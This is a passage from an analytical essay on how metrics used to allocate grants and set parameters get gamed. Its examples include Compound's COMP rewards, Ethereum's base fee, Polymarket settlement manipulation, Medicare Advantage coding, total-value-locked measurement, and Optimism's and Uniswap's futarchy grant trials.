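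If traders expected this, decision selection bias would explain the pattern. Suppose that a feature has a 20% chance of success, and that Ford would always test it if it would succeed but only a third of the time if it would fail. The chance of success if Ford tests it is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/3), or about 43%, so a trader who bid 43% would not be making a mistake. Sellers would also gain little by betting against a feature that everyone disliked, since Ford would probably never test it.

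Other explanations fit too. Employees may have been too hopeful about their company's ideas, or too few traders may have been willing to bet against a colleague's feature. Nobody has shown that the traders knew about the cancellations when they set their prices. Ford was also worried that settling the bets would reveal its research results to everyone in the market, and it stopped using those results partway through, which left traders to guess each other's opinions. The prices were only advice, so the Ford markets can't show what happens when a price determines the decision.

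## People who game the rule

Adversarial Goodhart covers people who want the metric, or the decision based on it, to come out a particular way. The traders in the coin examples, by contrast, distorted prices while trying only to bet well. Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart by whether the people gaming the metric already had a motive or the rule's designers gave them one.

In what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial misalignment, which they consider the case closest to Campbell's law, an outsider influences the options knowing that the fund will select on its metric. Write the metric as M = G + X, where G is the fund's goal and X is the discrepancy, and let A be how much the outsider likes an option, with negative values for dislike. The outsider favours options for which A × X is high. Suppose an exchange recruits the fund's 22 applicants and wants the winners to be teams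 that use its token. It puts forward teams that use the token and whose deposits overstate their merit, and teams that don't use it and whose deposits understate their merit. The fund then picks the five teams with the most deposits, and most of them use the token, although nobody has falsified a figure.

The other group is named after a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. In a "normal cobra effect", people change the metric through a cause that the designers had ignored or assumed constant, such as the teams' bonuses for early depositors.

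In a "non-causal cobra effect", people respond to the incentive only by selecting among options. If each of the 22 teams forecasts ten versions of its product and submits the one with the best forecast, the fund is in effect choosing from 220. If the forecast errors are normally distributed, the larger pool still gives the fund a better winner, so this kind of gaming can do harm only if they are not.

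### Is the category too broad?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" covers far more than the other three labels, and that it describes agents while the others describe statistics. Its author came to accept the category but wanted to subdivide it. Sometimes the behaviour that scores best is the wrong behaviour. In other cases the right behaviour scores best, but small steps earn the wrong reward. The essay's example is a tax of 10% on incomes up to some level and 15% on the whole of any higher income. If the level is $50,000, earning one more dollar adds about $2,500 in tax. An agent may also find it easier to corrupt the report than to achieve the goal, as when executives with earnings bonuses inflate the earnings they announce.

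In his reply, Manheim agrees that the adversarial case was less clear than the others and needed more work. He adds that every failure involving several agents is also one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This largely concedes the point about definitions, since "adversarial" then describes who causes a failure, not what form it takes.

The label still matters in practice, because opponents respond to corrections. A fund that learns how far forecasts overstate merit can lower them accordingly, and the forecast errors won't change in response. But if it learns how far applicants inflate their deposits and corrects for that, the applicants can inflate them further. A designer most needs to know whether opponents can manipulate the thing the rule pays for, an input used to set a parameter, or a measurement that settles their bets.

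### When a threshold is worth reaching

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a game with two moves. The designer publishes a rule. Each person then changes the measured feature if a favourable decision is worth more to them than the money or effort required. A designer who anticipates these changes can choose a different rule. One of the paper's examples is the number of books in a family's home, which predicts how well a child does at school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could get their children in by buying books and leaving them unread.

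Suppose the fund stops ranking applicants and pays $1 million to every team with at least $20 million of deposits, because teams above that line have usually done well. If a team can attract more deposits by paying a bonus of 10 cents per dollar, it will buy at most $10 million of them to get the grant.

| Deposits without bonuses | Cost of reaching $20m | Cost of reaching $30m |
|---|---|---|
| $8m | $1.2m, not worth it | $2.2m, not worth it |
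| $12m | $0.8m, worth it | $1.8m, not worth it |
| $18m | $0.2m, worth it | $1.2m, not worth it |
| $22m | Nothing | $0.8m, worth it |
| $26m | Nothing | $0.4m, worth it |
| $35m | Nothing | Nothing |

With the threshold at $20 million, the fund pays five teams, including two it was meant to exclude. Raising the threshold to $30 million restores the intended list of three, but two of those three now spend $1.2 million of the $3 million in grants on bonuses to attract deposits that depositors will withdraw when the bonuses stop.

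The higher line works only because every team faces the same cost. If the $12 million team has a rich backer who will deposit money for 4 cents per dollar, it can reach $30 million for $720,000 and get a grant, while the better team with $18 million does not. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute a nearly optimal rule for a restricted class of cost functions, but showed that the problem is computationally intractable in general.

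A change in the metric need not be gaming. If the only way to attract deposits were to build a better service, the same incentive would raise G along with M. People game a rule when faking the feature costs less than improving what lies behind it. (Secrecy and random audits change that calculation, and belong with the design of the metric.)

### People the rule pays

Compound is an application on the Ethereum blockchain where users lend and borrow tokens. In June 2020 it began giving its users 2,880 of its own COMP tokens a day. Holders of COMP could vote on how Compound was run. Compound divided the daily tokens among its lending markets in proportion to the interest borrowers paid in each, and split each market's share equally between lenders and borrowers.

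The rewards gave people a new reason to pay interest, which had looked like a reasonable metric of use because people don't normally pay it unless they need to borrow. A high interest rate ordinarily drives borrowers away, but now it also brought a market a larger share of COMP. Borrowing surged in BAT, a token associated with a web browser's advertising scheme that had previously been in little demand.

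The same person could also lend and borrow at once. Suppose Compound lets users borrow 75 cents against each dollar they deposit. Someone who deposits $100, borrows $75, deposits that and keeps going ends up with about $400 of deposits and $300 of loans. If borrowers pay 10% and lenders earn 7%, the position costs $2 a year in interest, while depositing $100 without borrowing would earn $7. The loop is worth making if it earns over $9 a year more in COMP than the plain deposit. If COMP adds 5% a year to every dollar deposited or borrowed, the loop earns $35 in COMP, which is $30 more than the plain deposit.

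Within a few weeks, COMP holders voted to divide the rewards by the amount borrowed instead of the interest paid. This ended the advantage of expensive markets and created one for cheap ones. Borrowing moved to DAI, a token that tracks the dollar, and for a time Compound's books showed more DAI on deposit than existed, because users had deposited the same tokens repeatedly. The patch had removed one distortion without addressing the fact that a user could manufacture the activity at little cost. (The false accounts in Optimism's contest, another way for one person to count several times, belong with the discussion of value locked.)

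Gaming can also persist when every record is true. Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, pays private insurers a fixed amount for each member in their Medicare Advantage plans. The amount rises with the member's recorded diagnoses, so that insurers have less reason to avoid sick people. But this also encourages insurers to search medical files and visit members at home to find more diagnoses. Most doctors in traditional Medicare are paid for each service, so they have less reason to record every illness.

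Accurate recording can still lead to overpayment. In a simplified example, suppose doctors in traditional Medicare record a disease only when it is severe, and such patients cost an extra $4,000 a year. The formula therefore adds $4,000 for each member with the diagnosis. An insurer has 100 members with the severe form and 300 with a mild form that costs an extra $500. If it correctly records all 400, it receives an extra $1.6 million for $550,000 of extra care.

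The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, projected in its March 2025 report that the government would pay about $84 billion more for Medicare Advantage members in 2025 than it would have spent on them in traditional Medicare. It attributed about $40 billion of this to more intensive recording of diagnoses, and most of the rest to plans attracting people who cost less than their diagnoses predict. The estimate already allows for a 5.9% cut that the government applies to all the plans' risk scores.

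Insurers' trade groups dispute the comparison. They argue that the commission's comparison group includes people without full coverage, who differ from plan members, and this could change the estimate. They also argue that traditional Medicare records too few illnesses. That may well be right, but it doesn't answer the charge, because the formula's dollar amounts came from those sparser records. A uniform cut has the same weakness as the fund's higher line, since it penalises the insurers that record least and leaves the most aggressive ones ahead.

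### People who can move an input

A rule that sets a parameter may pay nobody directly, but people still gain or lose from where the parameter ends up. Ethereum's base fee is a simple example. Each transaction pays this fee per unit of "gas", which measures the computing work involved, and the protocol destroys the money. After every block of transactions the protocol adjusts the fee:

new fee = old fee × (1 + (gas used − target) / (8 × target))

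A block can hold twice the target, so a full block raises the fee by 12.5%, an empty one lowers it by 12.5%, and a block on target leaves it unchanged. The rule is a set-point controller designed to keep blocks half full.

The rule is vulnerable because one participant, the proposer, decides what goes into each block. Proposers keep the tips that users add but don't receive the base fee. Suppose a target-sized block holds one unit of space, the base fee is 100 per unit, tips are 2 per unit, and the same proposer has two turns in a row.

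1. If the proposer fills both blocks to the target, it collects tips of 4 and the base fee stays at 100.
2. If it leaves the first block empty, it gives up tips of 2 and the base fee falls to 87.5.
3. The second block has room for all the transactions that have been waiting. With tips unchanged, the proposer collects 4, as before. If users compete for the space and offer as much in total as they used to pay, tips rise to 14.5 per unit and the proposer collects 29.
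4. The full block then raises the base fee to about 98.4.

The designers of the fee had noted that a producer with more than half of the network's mining power might profit from such a strategy. *Base Fee Manipulation in Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (Azouvi, Goren and colleagues, 2023) showed that a producer with less than half can profit too, and that smaller producers sometimes do best by joining in. The analysis is theoretical and assumes rational users and producers. In the example, the profit depends on the third step, and a proposer who doesn't get the second turn loses 2 while someone else gets the benefit.

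Lowering the fee by an eighth costs the proposer one block's tips, plus anything it would have earned by choosing the order of the transactions. Raising the fee by an eighth costs far more, because someone has to fill the spare unit of space and pay a base fee of 100 that nobody gets back. Destroying the fee therefore protects users well against artificially high fees but poorly against artificially low ones.

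Some lending applications similarly adjust interest rates based on utilisation, the share of deposits that borrowers have taken out. The rate keeps rising while utilisation is above a target and keeps falling while it is below. *Attacks on Dynamic DeFi Interest Rate Curves* (Chitra, Erins and Kulkarni, 2023) analyses how a participant can exploit such a rule to take more than a proportional share of the interest.

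Suppose a pool has $100 million of deposits and $80 million of loans at 5%, with a target utilisation of 80%. For each point of utilisation above the target, the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day. A lender who owns $30 million of the deposits withdraws $15 million. Utilisation rises to 94%, and after five days the rate has reached about 12%. The lender then puts the money back. Utilisation returns to 80%, so the rule leaves the rate at about 12%.

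The lender gave up about $8,200 of interest on the $15 million. It now earns about $4,600 more a day, so it recovers that interest in less than two days. The manoeuvre fails if other lenders supply the missing funds or if borrowers can repay quickly, because utilisation and the rate would then fall. Chitra and colleagues likewise conclude that the value of these controllers depends on how strongly lenders and borrowers respond to rates.

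The people around each controller still maximise their own income, even though the controller itself maximises nothing. They can use the formula to calculate exactly how much a given change in the input will move the parameter. In the lending example, the metric ends at its target, but the harm is in the interest rate, which the target doesn't cover.

### People who trade on the measurement

A trader whose contract pays according to a measurement can profit by changing it. Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on future events, launched a five-minute Bitcoin contract in February 2026. It pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of the five minutes is at or above its price at the start. Until August, the contract settled on a single reading of a price that combines many exchanges.

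*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines Bitcoin trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the launch of a five-minute prediction-market contract on Bitcoin's price. After the launch, the net flow of orders in the last ten seconds before each settlement, relative to the rest of the five minutes, was about 50% higher than before. The increase was far larger in the roughly 6% of cases where the contract's odds were still close to even. In those cases, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, as one would expect if somebody had pushed the price without any news.

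Say a trader holds 10,000 contracts that cost 10 cents each because the market price implies a 10% chance that they pay $1. Dai and colleagues found that when heavy late trading went against a side the market had priced at 90% or more, that side lost 34% of the time. If the trader's own late trading can raise the chance to 34%, the contracts' expected value rises from $1,000 to $3,400. This might require buying $1.7 million of Bitcoin and selling it straight afterwards. If buying and selling costs 0.05% of that amount, including fees, the trader spends $850 for an expected gain of $2,400. The trade remains worthwhile until the cost passes about 0.14%.

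Dai and colleagues counted a five-minute period as manipulated if its late trading was among the most unusual 10%. About 1,600 periods met this test. In those periods, 821 wallets gained $8.2 million and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. In the other periods, the same wallets roughly broke even.

Those profits are weaker evidence than they look, because the study used profits to identify manipulators. It counted any wallet that took part in at least five manipulated periods and made at least $2,000 in them. Among some 243,000 wallets, this filter will also catch lucky traders, who would break even elsewhere just as real manipulators might. The 34% figure has a similar problem, since real late news would also bring heavy trading and upset near-certain bets. The timing of the extra orders, their concentration in close cases and the quick reversals are more convincing because they don't depend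 on who won.

Hedging is another possible explanation. A dealer who has sold contracts might buy Bitcoin to offset the risk. Dai and colleagues reply that a nearly decided contract leaves almost nothing to hedge, and that a dealer would build up the position over the five minutes instead of in the last few seconds.

A change in the contract provided a further test. From 14 August, Polymarket settled it on the average price over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the result by only a sixth as much. Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the first change, on 7 August, with the 79 days from 14 August:

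| | Single price | 60-second average |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in late order flow, compared with before any of these contracts | 30% | 13% |
| Extra late order flow when the contract was close to even | Large | Not detectable |
| Losses by sides priced at 90% or more, after a push against them | 27% | 2.5% |
| The same, without a push | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The profits of the 921 wallets identified in the earlier period fell from $7.4 million to $8,000 in manipulated periods. Their profits would also have fallen if they had only been lucky before, so the order flow is again the better evidence. Late orders had risen only 7% in Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which had also settled on a single price. A longer contract gives ordinary trading more time to move the price, so a final push is less likely to decide the result.

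The possibility of manipulation also affects bets that nobody manipulates. In the theoretical model of Dai and colleagues, the dealers who set Bitcoin prices can see that someone has bought a contract, but not whether the buyer is a manipulator. They therefore treat a late purchase of Bitcoin as possible manipulation and raise the price less in response. Purchases based on real information also move the price less, so an ordinary buyer of the contract wins less often than the odds suggest. Bitcoin becomes easier to trade because dealers have less to fear from informed traders, but its closing price reflects less information.

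The grant fund could borrow the idea of averaging. At 4% a year, a trader who adds $50 million to a project's deposits for one settlement day gives up about $5,500 of interest. Raising a 30-day average by the same amount costs about $164,000, though a trader with enough contracts might still pay that.

### Do manipulators pay for better prices?

Manipulators can also trade only to move the market price, without changing the metric, hoping to influence whoever relies on that price. Hanson argues that they make a market more accurate because they subsidise better-informed traders. He and Ryan Oprea model this in a 2009 paper, *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*. In Dai and colleagues' summary of the model, a manipulator's orders raise the return on informed trading, which can make the price more accurate.

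Suppose a study costing $1,000 would show that a contract priced at 50 cents is worth 40. In a quiet market, a trader who did the study might sell 5,000 contracts at an average of 5 cents above their value before the price fell. That would make only $250, so nobody would do the study. If a manipulator is buying 50,000 contracts at an average of 48 cents, a trader who did the study could make $4,000 by selling to the manipulator. The study is then worth doing, and the resulting sales may leave the price closer to 40 cents than it would have been without the manipulator.

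For this to work, traders must expect manipulation or at least be able to recognise it. Some of them must have better information, or be able to get it for less than they would gain. They also need enough money and time to act before anyone uses the price. Finally, the manipulator must be unable to change the result. In the Polymarket case, a trader who correctly judged where Bitcoin was heading could still lose money to a manipulator who pushed its price in the last few seconds.

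Decision markets weaken the subsidy that a manipulator gives to traders who correct the price. If those traders sell an overpriced option until it falls below the threshold, the fund doesn't choose it, and both they and the manipulator get refunds. The traders can therefore profit only if their correction is too small to change the decision, unless the fund makes some of its choices at random.

### How long a false price lasts

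Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested whether other traders reverse a manipulator's effect on the price. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money site where users could at the time convert the currency into charitable donations. In each, they randomly chose to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 or do nothing. They spent no more than $2 on any one market.

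The average difference between the raised and lowered markets began at 10 points. It was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. A rule that averaged prices over the first week would therefore have kept at least three-quarters of the original push.

The push faded faster in markets with more traders. After a week, 33% of it had faded in markets with more traders than the median, and 17% in the others. The figure was 47% in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, and 23% elsewhere, though this difference could more easily be due to chance than the first. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37% of the push had faded.

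Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a false price lasts because traders learn from it. They simulated a market in which a few traders with differing views never changed their minds, and about 40% of a push eventually disappeared. None of it disappeared when traders adopted the market price as their own view. A trader who reads a 5-point rise as a sign that somebody knows something has no reason to bet against it. Hanson's informed traders therefore have to be confident that the price is wrong, as well as being better informed. Small pushes may succeed for the same reason, since a jump of 40 points would look suspicious. In a 1998 study of racetrack betting, Colin Camerer found that the effect of his large bets disappeared within about 20 minutes, but he cancelled the bets before the races, and the bettors had more experience of similar events.

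Most of the Manifold markets were small, with an average of 27 traders at the time of the bet. To test whether real money mattered, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Other traders again reversed much of the change, but over the following week prices stayed higher in the markets they had pushed up than in those they had pushed down.

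A market that decides a $1 million grant would attract more scrutiny than a Manifold question, and more determined manipulators. The experiment shows that correction can take months in a thin market. A fund running 22 markets at once would probably have several thin ones, and if two projects are a few points apart around fifth place, modest price manipulation could decide which one gets the money.

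### What suspicion does to decision makers

Manipulation can also do damage by making people distrust correct prices. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan studied this in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, using a laboratory experiment with 14 groups of students, each with eight traders and four managers.

1. The computer picks one of three possible states of the world. It tells half of the traders that one of the two wrong states is false, and tells the other half the same about the other wrong state. Together, the traders know the answer.
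2. For two minutes they trade three securities, one for each state. The security for the true state pays 10 units and the others pay nothing.
3. The managers see the prices and vote on which state's policy to carry out. The right policy earns each of them 400 units and a wrong one costs 400, while keeping the status quo earns 100.
4. In some rounds, two of the eight traders are manipulators. They receive 1,000 units if the managers adopt the policy for the state that those two traders know to be false.

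Seven groups learned before each round whether it included manipulators. In the other seven, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance.

Without manipulators, the true state had the highest price more than 90% of the time, whether or not people suspected manipulation. With manipulators, this fell to 75% in the informed groups and 68% in the others. The manipulators mostly blurred the prices and seldom made the false state look best.

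The managers lost more by reacting to suspicion. In rounds where people suspected manipulators but there were none, always following the highest price would have earned an average of 374 units. The managers' votes were worth 237, because some chose the status quo and others voted against the market. When there were manipulators, the votes were worth less than the 100 units available from ignoring the market. Yet a manager who always followed the highest price in the informed groups would have been right 75% of the time and averaged about 200 units.

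An automated rule that always followed the highest price would have earned more than the managers, on average, in every version of the experiment, because the managers became suspicious of the prices. This is an argument for automation, but it assumes that manipulators would behave the same way under the rule. The managers' distrust also reduced the chance that a false price would win anyone 1,000 units. The rule would make that prize more reliable, so manipulators would have reason to spend more on winning it. In the experiment, they could not bring in more money and made up only a quarter of the traders.

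Other laboratory results are mixed. Choo and colleagues report that in Deck, Lin and Porter (2013), manipulators made prices completely uninformative, and inexperienced forecasters who relied on them did worse than chance. An earlier study by Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) found no loss of accuracy, because the other traders expected biased orders and discounted them. Everyone in that study knew that some traders had a reason to manipulate. Choo and colleagues found that announcing the manipulators' presence helped ordinary traders only slightly, so traders probably also need to be able to work out which price is wrong.

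## Value locked and other activity counts as the metric

In the laboratory experiments, the researchers decided what each security would pay, so nobody could dispute the result. A grant programme that uses total value locked (TVL) to settle payouts lacks that certainty, because TVL depends on token prices, on who is paying depositors to stay, and on a website's rules about which deposits to include.

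### What value locked records

Because TVL is calculated at current prices, it can rise while depositors are leaving. Suppose a lending service holds 10,000 ether at $2,000 each, for a TVL of $20 million. Over three months, depositors withdraw 1,000 ether while the price rises to $2,600. TVL is now $23.4 million, or 17% higher, although a tenth of the ether has been withdrawn. A fund that pays for growth in TVL would be paying this service for the rise in ether's price.

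Butter, the company that built the two grant markets described below, preferred activity metrics to token prices. Its 2024 slides, *futarchy today*, list "confounding" among its reasons. Total value locked (TVL) is still subject to some of this confounding because it depends on the prices of the deposited tokens.

TVL can also count the same money several times. *Piercing the Veil of TVL* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an investor who puts $1,000 of staked ether into Lido, an application that issues a receipt token for the deposit. The investor then deposits the receipt in MakerDAO, a lending application, as security for a loan. TVL across the two applications is now $2,000, though the investor put in only $1,000. In a longer chain through six applications, $1,000 is counted as about $4,750.

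Luo and colleagues propose counting only tokens that are not claims on other crypto tokens, which they call total value redeemable. At the peak of activity in December 2021, total value locked (TVL) was about twice this amount, a gap of roughly $140 billion. The ratio of TVL to redeemable value tends to be higher when crypto markets are doing well, so TVL overstates the underlying money most when TVL itself is high. A rule calibrated in quiet times would therefore rely on a more inflated figure during a boom, which is an example of extremal Goodhart. TVL also falls faster in a crash. In a simulation of six applications, a 25% fall in the price of ether lowered TVL by about $1 billion more than it lowered redeemable value, because the applications sold off borrowers' collateral.

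*DeXposure* (2025) objects that credit always involves several claims on the same asset, so removing the duplicates hides the amount of borrowing and how closely applications depend on one another. That information is useful for studying financial risk, but less useful to a fund that wants to attract more users, because one investor can create all the duplicates alone.

### Which deposits count

Most people take TVL figures from DefiLlama, a website that relies on outside contributors to write the code that calculates each application's TVL. At the end of 2024, its total for Ethereum ranged from $80 billion to $190 billion, depending on which kinds of deposit the reader chose to include. Saggese, Fröwis and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verifiability of Total Value Locked (TVL) in Decentralized Finance*, ran the site's code for 939 applications on Ethereum and found that 10.5% took some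 or all of their data from external servers. When they recalculated TVL for 400 applications from blockchain records, using only standard queries, their figures matched the published ones for 46.5%. A mismatch does not prove that anyone cheated, but Saggese and colleagues cite a case of adversarial Goodhart on the Solana blockchain, where developers designed applications to inflate the total.

Honest parties also disagree about which assets to include in TVL. Optimism, one of a group of connected blockchain networks called the Superchain, funds projects with its own token, OP. In early 2025 its stated aim was to increase the Superchain's TVL. Its Grants Council, an elected committee, gave 2 million OP to Spark, an application for savings and lending. A Council member pointed out that Spark had about $400 million available for people to swap. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*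 counted only $20 million, because DefiLlama excludes assets that sit idle under an application's own control. The grant brought in about $200 of deposits per OP on the first definition and $10 on the second.

The analysts also had to deal with overlapping payments. Sake Finance, a lending service, gained $9 million in deposits while three programmes were rewarding its depositors. The analysts credited each grant with between 1% and 50% of the increase in deposits, depending on the size of the other programmes and on how much of the application the grant covered. These percentages are untested estimates of cause and effect. One critic thought it absurd to credit Spark's grant with only half of Spark's deposits, arguing that Spark would not have launched on those networks without the grant.

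The calculation was also disputed. The analysis measured the growth of a project called Bedrock from 20 March, although Bedrock received no OP until 29 May. The same critic objected that the analysis also divided by the whole grant of 235,000 OP when Bedrock had received only 94,000. Correcting the divisor alone raises the result from $5.40 per OP to $13.60. The Council also complained that the Foundation, which supports the network, had introduced the discounts during the season and applied them to grants already made.

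### Two ways to choose from 22 projects

Optimism's futarchy contest in spring 2025 is the closest real case to the hypothetical grant fund. The Foundation gave the same list of 22 projects to a decision market and to the Grants Council, and each chose five projects to receive 100,000 OP apiece. Forecasters in the market estimated how much each project's TVL on the Superchain would grow over the 84 days from 20 March to 12 June if the project got a grant. The contest measured growth in dollars between two seven-day averages of DefiLlama's figures.

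Forecasters traded play tokens, so they risked no money. Newcomers received 50 tokens per account, and people with a record in Optimism's governance received more. Anyone could therefore gain more influence over the grants by opening several accounts. Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots, which left 430 forecasters, so about nine in ten sign-ups were probably fake. Using real money would largely prevent this form of adversarial Goodhart, because someone who splits $1,000 between 20 accounts still has only $1,000 to trade.

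No project could receive two grants, so the Council's money went further down its list when the market had already funded its choices. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* gives both rankings:

| Project | Market's rank and forecast | Council's rank and score | Who funded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | 1 ($59m) | 2 (27) | Market |
| SuperForm | 2 ($48m) | 3 (26) | Market |
| Balancer & Beets | 3 ($47m) | 6 (16) | Market |
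| Avantis | 4 ($44m) | Below tenth | Market |
| Polynomial | 5 ($41.2m) | Below tenth | Market |
| Silo | 6 ($41.2m) | 8 (10) | Council |
| Extra Finance | 7 ($39.7m) | 1 (34) | Council |
| Reservoir | 8 ($38.8m) | 5 (17) | Council |
| Gyroscope | 10 ($37.4m) | 4 (19) | Council |
| QiDAO | Below tenth | 7 (11) | Council |

The comparison used each method's original top five. TVL in the market's five grew by about $32.5 million more than in the Council's five. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the Council's top five by one point. A random draw of five would have included Balancer & Beets 23% of the time, so its presence on one list is weak evidence of which method is better.

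The market has slightly more in its favor, because its five picks included the two projects that grew most. A random draw would include both about 4% of the time. But the market also picked the worst performer of all the projects that either method chose. Optimism suggests that forecasters were more willing than a committee to back risky projects. The prizes may have encouraged this. According to Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards*, percentage profit made up 75% of a forecaster's score, and the top forecasters won OP. Under such a rule, a newcomer with 50 free tokens does best by staking them all on something unlikely, because finishing last is no worse than finishing in the middle.

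### Forecasts almost eight times too high

The five winning forecasts add up to about $239 million, but a reply to Optimism's report put the actual gain at about $31 million. The winner's curse probably accounts for some of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because Optimism found that forecasters overestimated growth across all the projects, and by more than the projects themselves did.

Optimism offers several other explanations. Traders used play money, so inflated forecasts carried no financial penalty. The market's opening liquidity may have given them a number to anchor on, which would be ordinary bad forecasting. People connected with a project could also push up its price to win the grant, which would be adversarial. An error common to every project would not change the ranking, but anchoring tends to bring forecasts closer together, so the ranking depends on small differences.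 Polynomial finished ahead of Silo for fifth place by about $36,000 on forecasts of $41.2 million.

Rocket Pool's measured TVL on the Superchain began at zero and stayed there, although the market had ranked the project first and the Council had ranked it second. Rocket Pool takes deposits of ether and issues a token, rETH, in exchange. It planned to use the grant to increase the use of rETH on the Superchain, but rETH held in other applications did not count as Rocket Pool's TVL. A Council member wrote that two of the Council's selections apparently had no way to gain TVL under the contest's definition.

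The market's interface displayed the definition, so traders could have worked this out and profited by betting against Rocket Pool. Even if knocking it out of the top five had cancelled their bets, they could have pushed its forecast down from $59 million to about $42 million and still profited. Too few did so, though real money might have attracted someone who read the rules more carefully.

None of the four variants fits this case well. Regressional Goodhart comes closest, since the option with the highest forecast is likely to have a large error. But the mistake was already in the list of candidates before anyone applied pressure to the metric. The grant may also have achieved something despite a result of zero. If more people used rETH in other applications, the grant advanced Optimism's goal, but the metric counted the growth under those applications.

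### The Council's objections

A representative of the Grants Council attacked the comparison in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, a forum discussion of the next season's budget. The representative's most damaging claim was that Balancer & Beets lost TVL when measured in ether, and that most of the movement in TVL came from prices, not new deposits. If so, the project behaved like the lending service with 9,000 ether, and the market won largely because prices rose. Singling out the best performer afterward would then have exposed the evaluation itself to regressional Goodhart.

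The Council also objected to TVL as a measure of a grant's success. It had given Beets a low score because it thought the project would spend its OP inefficiently. A project can waste a grant and still grow for other reasons, and the contest would count that growth as a success.

Another complaint was that the Council had to rank projects without knowing how they would use the money. One member, who left some votes blank, said the list amounted to names on a spreadsheet. The Foundation replied that it had advised the Council to run its usual application process but left the decision to the Council. Either way, the contest didn't test the Council's usual process of questioning applicants and negotiating terms. The member suggested comparing the market with random selection instead, which would be a cheaper and fairer test.

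### Did the grants make a difference?

Even if the market had picked the projects that would grow most, the grants might have added nothing, because the forecasts covered each project's total growth with a grant, including growth that would have happened without one. Decision selection bias is a separate problem, and would remain if forecasters instead estimated only the growth caused by the grant.

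In a follow-up to the *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, Optimism used regression discontinuity to test for an effect of the grants. The fifth and sixth projects had almost identical forecasts, but only the fifth received a grant from the market. If projects on either side of that cutoff are otherwise alike, any later difference between them should come from the grant. The analysis used 8,514 daily observations, from December 2024 to June 2025, on five projects the market funded and 17 it did not.

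Grants appeared to raise total value locked (TVL) after three months. When the analysts adjusted for each project's growth before its grant, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. One would expect this pattern from causal Goodhart, where growing projects attract high forecasts and keep growing with or without a grant.

However, the analysis can't show that the grants failed. Thousands of daily observations give a clearer picture of each project, but the treated group still has only five projects. A more serious problem is that the Council funded five of the 17 "untreated" projects, including Silo, the one just below the line. If that money arrived before June, the regression was partly comparing funded projects with other funded projects.

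The grants' effect would probably have been too small to detect easily in any case. Among 17 of the Council's ordinary grants that season, the median brought in $3.67 of TVL per OP and the best $44, after the analysts' discounts. A grant of 100,000 OP would therefore bring in about $370,000 at the median rate and $4.4 million at the best. The two top-five lists differed by three projects each, so even if all three picks unique to the market had done as well as the best of those 17 grants, their grants would account for only $13 million of the $32.5 million difference. Forecasts of $40 million to $60 million were thus almost entirely forecasts of what the projects and the market would do without the grants.

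### Paying for the difference

The obvious remedy is to ask forecasters to predict the metric with and without the grant, and to fund the project with the largest gap. The Uniswap Foundation, which supports the Uniswap cryptocurrency exchange, tried this in July 2025. It offered $100,000 to one of four lending services (Compound, Euler, Morpho and Venus) to increase its total value locked on Unichain, a network built for Uniswap. In the Foundation's report on the trial, Geer (2025) says that 29 forecasters traded just over $70,000 in five days and that Morpho won.

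It is unclear which rule decided the grant. According to Geer's report, it went to the project with the greatest difference between its "funded" and "not funded" forecasts. But the launch announcement, *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols* (Geer, 2025), had said that it would go to the project with the highest forecast TVL. Under that rule, Morpho would have been hard to beat. It already had $128 million on Unichain, while Compound had about $35 million, according to AlphaGrowth's *Unichain growth CFM 1*, and Venus had $21.7 million, according to the application from its representative, Brad.

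Thirty days later, Morpho's average TVL was $207 million, which Geer describes as 11.8% higher than expected. The expected figure appears to be Morpho's own forecast. Liam, who submitted Morpho's application, had forecast $185 million with the grant and $150 million without it, and $207 million is almost exactly 11.8% above $185 million.

The grant's effect is $207 million minus the TVL that Morpho would have had without it, which nobody observed, so beating this forecast doesn't show what the grant caused. If that TVL was $150 million, the grant added $57 million, more than Liam had predicted. If Morpho was growing faster than Liam realised, it might have reached $200 million without the grant. The forecast with the grant was too low, which is a reason to suspect that the forecast without it was too low as well.

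Several other things could have raised Morpho's TVL. It had grown to $128 million in Morpho's first month on Unichain. Morpho's governing body had approved a separate $500,000 rewards package there. *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update* (Walsh, 2025) lists a further $250,000 from the Foundation for lending incentives and a larger campaign run by another company. The trial also measured TVL in dollars, so rising token prices would have counted as growth.

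The definition of TVL made looping especially rewarding because the total included borrowed funds, according to Uniswap Foundation's *About the Conditional Funding Markets (CFM) category*. The Compound user described earlier, who looped $100 into $400 of deposits and $300 of loans, would add $400 to this total but only $100 to one that left out borrowed funds. Liam's application said the grant would fit Unichain's plans to encourage a "looping trade" in ether and tokens backed by it. Some people want that kind of leverage, so looping need not be gaming, but $100 looped this way counted four times as much as a plain $100 deposit.

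It also makes later figures hard to interpret. Walsh reports that Morpho reached $140 million on Unichain in September. Either a third of the deposits had been withdrawn since August, as often happens with paid deposits, or Walsh's figure excludes loans. The trial ended too early to show which. Under an earlier timetable in Uniswap Foundation's *Grant Opportunity*, the market would have settled after 84 days.

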